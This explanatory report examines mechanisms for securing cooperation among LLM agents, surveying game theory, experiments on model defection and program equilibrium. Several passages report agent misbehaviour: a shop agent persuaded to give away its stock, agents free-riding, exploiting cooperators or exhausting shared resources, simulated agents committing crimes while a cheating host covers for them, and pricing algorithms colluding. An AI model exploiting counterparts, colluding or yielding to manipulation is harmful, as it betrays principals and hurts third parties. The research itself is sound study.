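# Securing cooperation among autonomous LLM agents: interpretable and verifiable mechanisms

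## Why AI agents will deal with one another, and what it means to secure their cooperation

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a large amount of writing. An LLM agent is an LLM that can use tools, for example to send messages, run code, place orders or move money, and that works with some independence on someone's behalf. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents that book, buy and bargain will often deal with other agents whose principals want something different.

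Two such agents may fail to cooperate even when both would benefit, because neither has grounds to rely on the other. A cooperation mechanism is a change to the rules of an interaction, or to the information available in it, that makes cooperation worthwhile for agents that pursue only their own principals' interests. People have long used contracts, deposits and reputation for this purpose, and some of these mechanisms also work for software. Software also allows a few mechanisms that people cannot use with each other, because a program's source code can be shown to others before it acts.

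### Agents that already trade and delegate

Until recently, one company's agent could hand work to another company's agent only if engineers had written code for that pair. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, gives agents a common format for doing this. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and send it tasks "without a human brokering the handoff" (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). The foundation announced in August 2026 that it would host the protocol. Huawei uses A2A between the assistant in its operating system and the agents inside apps. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it to shopping, with one agent acting for the customer and another for the merchant.

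The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported A2A in April 2026, up from a little over 50 a year earlier. More than 60 payment and finance organisations supported a companion standard, the Agent Payments Protocol, which handles the authorisation of purchases. These figures come from the body that hosts A2A, and they don't show how many deals agents close. The standards' guarantees are also narrow. A signed agent card lets a reader check who stands behind an agent, but it isn't evidence that the agent will deliver what it offers.

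Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each agent had $100 to spend and worked from a short interview with the employee it represented. The agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, without human approval. In parallel runs, some employees were secretly represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle, with the same owner and the same buyer, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

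The people who got the worse deals did not notice, and rated them as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The participants were colleagues in a friendly setting, so the gap may be wider where the other side seeks profit. A principal who sees only the outcome of a negotiation can evidently miss that it went badly.

### Why generous agents are not the answer

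Training every agent to be kind, so that it shared freely and never pressed an advantage, would remove the need to secure cooperation, but it would also make agents too generous with their principals' money and secrets. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, give three examples. An agent with access to someone's bank account should not donate from it without permission, a contract negotiator should not offer to split the difference when a better deal is available, and a customer-service agent should not bend the returns policy because a caller keeps arguing.

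The last of these has happened in a milder form. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an AI agent running a shop to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A business would not want an agent so easily persuaded to deal with its suppliers.

The opposite policy, in which each agent serves its principal faithfully, does not bring cooperation either. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that if two principals have diverging interests, agents that serve them perfectly will act on those interests when they deal with each other. The problem comes from the agents' situation, as a very small game can show.

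### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two firms' agents have agreed to swap datasets. Each firm starts with 1 unit of value. Sending a good dataset takes 1 unit from the sender and gives the receiver 2. Each agent must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to send the real data (cooperate) or a worthless file (defect). The table gives the first firm's payoffs; the second firm's mirror them.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
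|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **First agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

If the second agent cooperates, the first gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the second defects, the first gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gains 1 either way, so the first agent should defect, and it doesn't need to predict what the other will do. The second agent faces the same payoffs and reaches the same conclusion. Both send worthless files and both firms end with 1, though each could have had 2 if both agents had cooperated.

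This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player form of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating although all are better off if all cooperate. Better reasoning does not help, because the reasoning that leads each party to defect is correct. Talking beforehand does not help either, because a promise to send the data does not change any of the four payoffs. Other papers use different numbers; Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, for example, use 5, 3, 1 and 0. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if the payoffs rank in this order, from highest to lowest: exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, being exploited. When the game repeats, a further condition usually applies: two rounds of mutual cooperation must give a player more than one round of exploiting plus one of being exploited, which holds here because the totals are 4 and 3.

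The argument holds the second agent's choice fixed while the first compares its options. Hammond and colleagues recount that some decision theorists reject this step when the players are near-copies of each other, as two agents running on the same model are. Such an agent might reason that its counterpart will reach the same conclusion it does, so the real choice is between 2 and 1. That may be right, but similarity only makes the choices match, and both agents can still defect. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents could talk, all settled on the same strategy, and all defected at the same time.

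Mutual defection here is a Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In symbols, strategies s₁\*, …, sₙ\* form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ,

uᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ\*),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and s₋ᵢ\* stands for what everyone else is doing. Checking the four outcomes of the data swap takes a moment. From mutual cooperation, either agent gains by defecting (2 becomes 3). When only one cooperates, that one gains by stopping (0 becomes 1). From mutual defection, an agent that switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so it stays put. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it is worse for both players than the outcome they could have reached together.

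Training every agent always to cooperate fails the same check. Every firm would get 2, but any one principal could then switch to a less scrupulous agent and get 3, leaving its counterpart with 0. Developers cannot prevent this as long as principals can choose among models. Principals are likely to pay attention to that choice, since it seems to matter more than their instructions. In *Project Deal*, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the experimenters controlled for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books for staff in six offices, also found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

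An agent's disposition still matters. Hammond and colleagues list cooperative dispositions as a direction worth pursuing, and suggest training vengefulness and zero-sum thinking out of models where possible. They add that it may be unrealistic to assume anyone can always adjust the objectives of other people's agents.

### What selection does to cooperators

Nash equilibrium describes players who compare their options. Agents can arrive at the same place with no such comparison, if people simply keep the ones that earn more and drop the others. The standard model of this is replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common. Let xᵢ be the share of type i in the population and let A be the table of payoffs, so that type i earns (Ax)ᵢ on average against a randomly drawn opponent. The average over the whole population is xᵀAx. Then

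dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

In this model, a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to that share times the difference between the type's payoff and the population average. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use the model to ask whether deceptive agents would displace cooperative ones. They explain the rule correctly in words, but their printed formula misplaces a bracket, so xᵢ multiplies only the type's own payoff and the full average is subtracted afterwards. With the formula as printed, the shares no longer add up to one.

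In the data swap, let x be the share of agents that always cooperate, the rest always defecting. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns 2x on average. A defector earns 3x + 1·(1 − x), which is 1 + 2x. The population average works out at 1 + x, so

dx/dt = x · [2x − (1 + x)] = −x(1 − x).

This rate of change is negative for every mixed population. If 90 per cent of agents cooperate at first, cooperators earn 1.8 and defectors 2.8, the average is 1.9, and the cooperators' share begins to fall at a rate of 0.09 per unit of time. (With the misplaced bracket, both shares would shrink at once.) The share keeps falling until almost no cooperators remain, and the average payoff falls from 1.9 towards 1. A defector never earns less than a cooperator, so a principal who looks at last month's earnings never sees a reason to switch back to cooperation.

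In this simplified model, agents meet at random, never remember one another and cannot refuse to deal. Cooperation mechanisms work by changing those conditions. The model's dynamics also give a demanding test for any mechanism, which is whether cooperators still earn at least the average once a few defectors appear.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Prisoner's Dilemma is one way dealings between agents can go wrong. Hammond and colleagues sort such failures into three kinds, according to whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

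Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions to reach it. In an experiment for the report, two language models had to clear the way for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right, the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They blocked the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Those were GPT-3.5 models, which are now old, but later models have had similar problems. When Anthropic set 80 agents to build a computer game together in 2026, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, and left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Some newer models got their changes accepted mainly by avoiding one another's files.

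The definition of conflict here is broader than the everyday one. It covers any outcome, among agents whose goals partly differ, that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would make at least one party better off and none worse off. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone's assistant does it, nobody can find a table and the restaurants are left half empty.

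Mutual defection in the data swap is conflict in this sense, since both firms prefer a payoff of 2 to a payoff of 1. Cheating a cooperator is not, because any change that helps the victim leaves the cheat worse off. A test for conflict alone would therefore pass an agent that lets others cheat it.

Collusion is cooperation that other people have good reason not to want. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude at drivers' expense. Each pair of stations was in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting meant cutting the price, which benefited drivers.

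Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating, which seems likely. But conflict and collusion come from incentives, so more capable agents may make them worse. A mechanism that prevents conflict by enforcing agreements will also enforce agreements to fix prices.

### Interpretable and verifiable

One simple mechanism for the data swap is a deposit. Before noon, each firm gives 1.5 to a third party, who keeps it if that firm's agent sends a worthless file. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector yields 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is less than the 0 from cooperating. Each agent therefore does best to cooperate whatever the other does, and any deposit above 1 would achieve this. In practice, both firms must understand what counts as a worthless file before they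 hand over the deposit, and someone must be able to establish what each agent sent without relying on that agent's word.

A strategy or agreement is *interpretable* if a person or another agent can read it and understand what it will do before it takes effect. A claim about an agent's behaviour is *verifiable* if another party can check it without trusting the agent. The claim may be that a particular strategy or agreement governs the agent, or that the agent did what it says it did. Either property can be present without the other.

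A promise can be readable without being enforceable. Suppose a seller's agent writes, "I will send the complete dataset at noon." The buyer can understand this but cannot check in advance that the agent will do it, and there is no penalty if the agent sends a worthless file. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) write in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that an agent can be given instructions, policies and agreements, but "text alone cannot make [the agent] comply". The agent may make a mistake, act on a malicious message, or serve someone else's interest. Training makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

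A rule can also be enforced even though nobody can read it. Suppose a neural network inspects each file and releases or withholds the deposits. Both firms can check through attestation that this exact network controls the deposits and that no money moves without it. Attestation is evidence, usually signed by hardware, that a particular piece of software is running on a machine. It makes the claim about what controls the deposits verifiable. But the rule consists of millions of numbers, and neither firm can tell beforehand which files will pass, so an honest seller could lose its deposit without anyone being able to explain why.

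*Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives a plausible example of the second case, a travel booking in which software blocks any action that would break the contract. One clause caps spending at 2,000 euros. Another requires hotels to be rated at least 7 out of 10 by a language model that both parties choose at signing, and the contract treats that model's rating as the truth. The software enforces both clauses equally strictly, but someone reading the contract can work out in advance only which bookings the spending cap would allow.

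Source code is attractive because it can be both interpretable and verifiable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast the inside of a neural network, which outsiders cannot read, with a short strategy program that people can inspect, test and sometimes prove things about, though the two did no such proofs themselves. When each player submits a program that reads the other's program before acting, cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a single-round game. But an agreement can be legible and strictly enforced and still be bad, and Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcement cannot fix a contract with the wrong terms.

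### Questions to put to any mechanism

Mechanisms for securing cooperation differ in what they require an agent to reveal, which may be its past actions, a description of its strategy, a test result or its full source code. More visibility generally makes it safer to rely on an agent, but it can also weaken that agent's bargaining position. A buyer's agent whose code reveals the most it will pay can expect to pay that amount. In some experiments, such as those of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents read each other's complete programs, though Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that real deployments may not be this open.

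A mechanism that removes the need to trust the other agent usually requires trust in someone else, who holds the deposit, keeps the record or wrote the software. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested what happens when that party is dishonest, using a simulated town of LLM agents from three organisations in which acts such as theft and intimidation counted as crimes. With an honest central host checking every action, there were no crimes. When the organisation that ran the host cheated, the host let through 71 crimes by that organisation's agents, upheld none of 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of the organisation's false accusations against innocent agents. The same cheating achieved nothing in 10 runs where each organisation checked a shared record for itself. The shared-record result needs independent repetition, because the three researchers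 designed parts of the system that did well, used a single model, and gave the agents no means of attacking the record. The result for the central host is hard to dispute, because its checks are only as reliable as the organisation that runs it.

*What happens if an agent cheats?* Some mechanisms block the forbidden act, and others detect it and penalize it. In the same town, signing every action did not change the level of crime when nothing used the signatures, so a verifiable record did no good by itself. Punishment was disappointing too. In one of the studies, a single agent whose assigned character rewarded conflict received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the sanctioned agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One offender is weak evidence about agents in general, but the result suggests asking who bears a penalty. Losing a deposit may not matter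 to the agent, but it costs the principal money, and the principal can replace the agent.

*Who outside the deal is affected?* The parties will not raise this question themselves, and a mechanism that only checks whether each of them kept the agreement will not detect harm to anyone else. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that agents in their town could still have agreed to act against a third, using only permitted actions, and that they did not measure whether any did. The deposit has the same limitation. Two petrol stations could each pay a deposit that they forfeit if they cut the price, and both could then keep the agreement at drivers' expense.

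## How LLM agents behave when nothing secures cooperation

Game theory predicts that self-interested players will defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. People often cooperate anyway, and language models learn from what people write, so the prediction may not hold for LLM agents. Researchers have tested whether it does by having models play social dilemmas for points.

### A baseline close to zero

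*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas with no cooperation mechanism. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played as reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The other three were Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off, a small Qwen model, and GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. The researchers instructed every model to maximise its own points.

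One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the data swap. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to keep 1 unit or put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half and the players split it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of what it puts in. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to invest, and a recipient decides whether to share the returns. The recipient earns more by keeping them, so the investor does better not to invest. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price gets that amount plus $2, and the other gets that amount minus $2. Each player therefore gains by undercutting the other by a dollar, until both name $2.

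Tewolde and colleagues rescaled payoffs to compare them across games, so that 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. With equal numbers of each model, the average rescaled payoff was 0.072.

Most of that small gain probably came from GPT-4o. It cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game, while the other models usually defected every time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average on this scale equals the share of cooperative moves. If one model in six cooperates half the time and the rest never do, the average is 0.083, which is close to what the experiment found. GPT-4o scored −0.132, worse than it would have scored if everyone had defected. The models that exploited it scored between 0.085 and 0.143.

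Tewolde and colleagues then applied replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, starting from equal shares, and the average fell to 0.021. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde explains that selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, which left the others with no model to exploit.

Each match-up ran only three times, so the scores for individual models are rough. The same six models averaged as much as 0.801 once a mechanism was in place, so their defection isn't a sign that they could not follow the games.

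### Reasoning as the suspect

Two papers from 2025 linked defection to reasoning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a four-player public goods game in which each player could keep 100 points or contribute them to a pot that doubled. The prompt set no goal. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out its reasoning first, its contribution rate fell steeply at five or six reasoning steps and was 33 per cent at fifteen. In one trial, the model's list of steps ended with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Having it reflect on its first answer and choose again cut cooperation by 58 per cent.

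Li and Shirado also compared models from four developers, with and without reasoning. Their Prisoner's Dilemma uses the data swap's payoffs multiplied by 100. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Models (without / with reasoning) | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
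| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every row of the table, but by very different amounts. In a ten-round version of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points and groups of four o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents by free-riding, and the GPT-4o agents gradually contributed less. The more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned overall.

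In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Every round, each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. Contributions grew by a factor of 1.6 before the group shared them equally. Each round, the agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. Agents could therefore avoid rewards and punishments, and the prompt again set no goal.

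The four non-reasoning models averaged between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens and never contributed 5 or fewer. People averaged 18.3 in the original experiment. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and o1-preview 9.2, and both contributed 5 or fewer more than half the time. o1-mini mostly joined the group without sanctions, where its stated reasoning was that nothing would make the others contribute, so it should keep everything.

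o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, which does not fit the theory that more reasoning means less cooperation. It contributed 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the high setting had only a single run.

*CoopEval* further weakens the case that reasoning makes models less cooperative. Gemini 3 Flash defected with its reasoning on or off, and the small Qwen model defected too. The Qwen result is weaker evidence because Tewolde and colleagues had every model except the non-reasoning Gemini write out its thinking before it chose. That step made GPT-4o less cooperative in Li and Shirado's trials, and it may explain why GPT-4o cooperated only half the time in *CoopEval*. Gemini 3 Flash defected even without that step, whereas its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had cooperated in 96 of 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas without reasoning.

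There were exceptions in both directions from the start. DeepSeek-V3 defected without reasoning in early 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned and still cooperated.

### Older models: kinder, or more confused

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The models were instructed to score as many points as possible in the long run. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 nevertheless cooperated more than people usually do, and readily forgave opponents that defected less than 30 per cent of the time. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated.

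Some of this cooperation looks like confusion. A random opponent does not react to the other player's moves, so cooperating with it brings no later benefit. Llama 2 also played an opponent that always defected. With the full history of the game in its prompt, Llama 2 switched to defecting within about ten rounds, then gradually returned to cooperating, and always cooperated after round 50. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting.

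In the best-known success among the older experiments, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave five agents a simulated lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately and then talked. The remaining fish doubled, up to the limit, so a group could take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock fell below 5 tons it collapsed for good. Across this scenario and two similar ones, groups of GPT-4o agents sustained the resource for all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs, compared with 47 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and 40 per cent for GPT-4-turbo. Most of the fifteen models tested never sustained it for the full twelve months.

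The fishery is not a strict no-mechanism case, because the same agents met every month and could talk. When Piatti and colleagues removed the conversations, agents overused the resource 22 per cent more. Even a selfish agent has reason to leave fish for next month, so many of the collapses were probably due more to poor planning than to greed. When asked to set a catch on their own, the models chose a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time.

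### Models of late 2026

Models plan much better now, but they still exhaust shared resources. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put teams of five copies of a model into an orchard where picked apples grow back faster if more apples remain nearby. The agents could not talk and had to discover some of the rules, such as which apples were worth most. All eight models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, eventually left the orchard with no apples. Those two clearly earned more than a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can, while the other six did only a little better. Opus 5.5, the strongest of the eight, wrote about the dilemma in its notes.

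The orchard resets after at most 400 steps, so a team loses nothing by eating the last apples just before the reset, and an empty orchard alone doesn't prove failure. The small advantage over the greedy program is stronger evidence of failure, because a team that harvested patiently should have beaten that program easily.

In a second environment, apples grew only if somebody cleaned a river, and fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. Guo and colleagues also tried mixed teams. One cooperative agent could keep the river clean, to its own disadvantage, but it could not save the orchard because it could not stop the others from eating.

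*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly older models in a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with a generous partner and 18 per cent with an exploitative one. The last round is the most relevant here because no later round can reward cooperation or punish defection. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated in that round, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini's choice depended partly on the partner's reputation.

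*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models tested cooperated more than people did, and a Qwen model cooperated in every round. People cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 per cent when partners changed, which makes sense because a partner who leaves cannot reciprocate. Most of the models did not make this adjustment. Their cooperation looks more like a habit than a considered choice, and such a habit is easy to exploit.

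### Why the newer models defect

The simplest explanation for the *CoopEval* baseline is that the models followed instructions to maximise their own points. But o1 defected in Li and Shirado's trials without such an instruction, and Llama 2 often cooperated despite one. The instruction may still explain part of the change since 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated under a prompt that set no goal, while Gemini 3 Flash defected under one that did. Because both the model and the prompt changed, this comparison cannot separate their effects. Rerunning *CoopEval*'s games without the instruction would help to do so.

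Tewolde and colleagues speculate in a footnote that developers now train all models, including those that answer without reasoning, on text that reasoning models produced. A model could then have learned to defect without having to reason its way to that choice each time. This would explain the Gemini result, and it is compatible with De Melo and colleagues' finding that newer models, even with their thinking budgets cut, understood a simple game better than the previous generation had. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated at a high rate with reasoning on, which suggests that training on reasoning traces does not necessarily lead to defection. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training included such traces.

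The Prisoner's Dilemma is also common in models' training data, so they may defect because they are repeating the textbook answer. De Melo and colleagues tested for this with a harmony game, which looks similar but makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. Older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, often because they were trying to match a hostile partner. Newer models cooperated every time, so they were evidently responding to the payoffs, at least in a game this easy. The models in *CoopEval* also defected in the Traveler's Dilemma and the simultaneous trust game, which are less familiar, so memorisation can't fully explain why models defect.

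### What a one-shot game can say about a deployed agent

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that experimenters can pay human subjects but not models, so they rely on models to act as if the points they play for mattered. In their own simulation, agents had to complete tasks to pay for their upkeep. Perrault and Wilder found that changing how they framed the task or what role they suggested could alter behaviour dramatically. They expect any single set of results to predict little about new settings.

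The experiments above support this. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3 of 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas in Li and Shirado's experiment, but contributed 14 of its 20 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game. GPT-5.2 defected in *CoopEval*, but with the generous partners in de Melo and colleagues' experiment it cooperated for much of the game, until the last round.

A one-shot score is a poor estimate of how often a purchasing agent will cheat a supplier, because real deals involve conversation, law, and principals who may want to do business again. The one-shot game shows how an agent behaves without any of these when it is told to do well for itself. Some dealings between agents will come close to that, such as a small purchase from an unknown seller in another country. A platform designer who has to plan for the worst case should take the low *CoopEval* baseline seriously, even if most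 encounters turn out better.

### Prompting and training for cooperation

The most direct remedy is to tell agents to cooperate. A prompt can give an agent a considerate persona or remind it of long-term consequences. Piatti and colleagues tried a version of the moral question "what if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. In a twelve-month simulation, the resource lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which many of the models had trouble working out, so some of the gain may have come from that information rather than the moral appeal.

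Another remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples or rewards. A developer can reward choices that follow a moral rule, such as not betraying a player who cooperates. The model then tends to follow the rule without a reminder in the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues cite work of this kind, but none of their six agents was fine-tuned this way, and they leave the question to future research.

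There is indirect evidence that training could help secure cooperation. Under identical prompts and with reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96 of 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas and o1 in 16. The gap must come from differences in how the two companies built their models, but the experiment can't show which differences mattered or whether either company intended this result.

Both remedies depend on somebody choosing to apply them. Tewolde argues that in an open system, where anyone can bring an agent, nobody can assume that every participant has received the same moral instruction. A principal whose agent lacks that instruction will often earn more. o1 out-earned GPT-4o in their mixed groups, and in *CoopEval* selection removed the one model that cooperated. Even without selection, one uncooperative agent can harm a group. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to maximise its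 own profit to an established group of four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs in which the resource survived the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

One objection is that selection favours defectors only if somebody supplies them. *CoopEval*'s six models come from just four developers. If the few companies behind the most capable models all trained them to cooperate, a principal looking for a less scrupulous agent might not find a good one. Prompting might not produce one either, since in Anthropic's book-trading experiment the choice of model affected results more than the principal's instructions did.

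This reply is convincing for a platform that admits only certain models, but weaker for an open market. Five of the eight models that Guo and colleagues tested have openly available weights, and anyone who runs such a model can fine-tune it to stop cooperating. Developers would also face their own social dilemma, because a company that sold a defecting agent could offer its customers more than its competitors could.

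The disposition worth training is to cooperate with those who will do the same, and developers could plausibly instil it. But in a single meeting with a stranger, an agent with that disposition still has to find out whether the stranger will cooperate, and it cannot learn this from its own training.

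## Programs that read each other's code: the theory

If both agents are programs, each can read the other's source code before moving and try to predict what the other will do. This changes the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a firm that replaces its agent with a defector also changes the code that the other firm's agent reads.

In an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the text of the other program and then outputs a move. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define the two-player case as follows. Let uᵢ be player i's payoff in the ordinary game, and let run(p, q) be the move that program p makes after reading program q. If the players submit p₁ and p₂, player i receives

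Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) = uᵢ(run(p₁, p₂), run(p₂, p₁)).

A pair of programs (p₁\*, p₂\*) is a program equilibrium if no player gains by replacing only their own program. For player 1 this means

U₁(p₁\*, p₂\*) ≥ U₁(p₁, p₂\*) for every program p₁ that the rules allow,

and the same must hold for player 2.

The usual argument for defection holds the other player's move fixed. Here only the other player's *program* is fixed, and it can play different moves against different opponents. The definition assumes that every allowed program eventually outputs a move. It also assumes that each player runs the program they show, which requires a separate mechanism to guarantee.

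### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that sustains cooperation compares two texts. Economists described it in the 1980s, and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built a general theory on it. The idea relies on a point that Tennenholtz credits to John von Neumann: a computer program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. In the data swap, the program would look like this, where `my_source` stands for the program's own text:

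```
def agent(other_source):
    if other_source == my_source:
        return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

If both firms submit this text, the texts match, both agents send real data and each firm gets 2. If the second firm submits anything else, the texts differ and the first firm's agent defects. The second firm then gets 1 if its own agent defects and 0 if it cooperates, both worse than 2. The same holds for the first firm, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

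Tennenholtz then showed how much further the trick goes. Define player i's threat point as

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

the lowest payoff to which the others can hold player i when i responds as well as possible. In the data swap it is 1, because a firm that faces a worthless file does best to send one too. Tennenholtz's folk theorem states that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold. The players must be able to reach those payoffs with some combination of moves, where each may randomise independently, and every player must get at least their threat point. To prove it, Tennenholtz has all players submit one text that lists the agreed moves along with a punishment for each player. If player i's text differs from the rest, the other programs carry out the punishment that holds i to vᵢ.

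The name "folk theorem" comes from repeated games. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) notes that patient players in these games can sustain a similarly wide range of payoffs because they can punish a defector in later rounds. A program can punish in the same round because it reads the other program before it moves.

The theorem covers unfair deals as well as fair ones. In the data swap, if the first agent cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q, the firms get 1 − p + 2q and 1 − q + 2p. If the first agent always cooperates and the second does so 60 per cent of the time, the firms get 1.2 and 2.4. Both are above 1, so suitable programs can sustain this deal too. The first firm cannot get better terms by changing only its own program.

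Exact comparison can prevent cooperation between programs that follow the same rule but are written differently. If the second firm's programmer writes `their_source` where the first wrote `other_source`, both agents defect and both firms get 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a changed comment is enough to cause this. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on cooperation between AI systems, told Filan (2026) in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that an extra space is enough too. Firms that can talk beforehand could agree on one text, but that gets hard when they write their programs at different times and for many purposes besides this game.

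A program could carry a list of approved program texts, but someone would have to choose them in advance. Researchers want a program that responds to how another program behaves, regardless of how its code is written. Oesterheld acknowledges that this kind of robustness has no agreed formal definition. Researchers prove that their programs are in equilibrium, then argue informally that small changes won't disrupt it.

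### Cooperating on a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a mathematical proof. A formal proof is a list of steps that each follow from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules, so a program can check it. The paper uses the axioms of Peano Arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. This theory can express statements about programs because a program's text can be encoded as a number.

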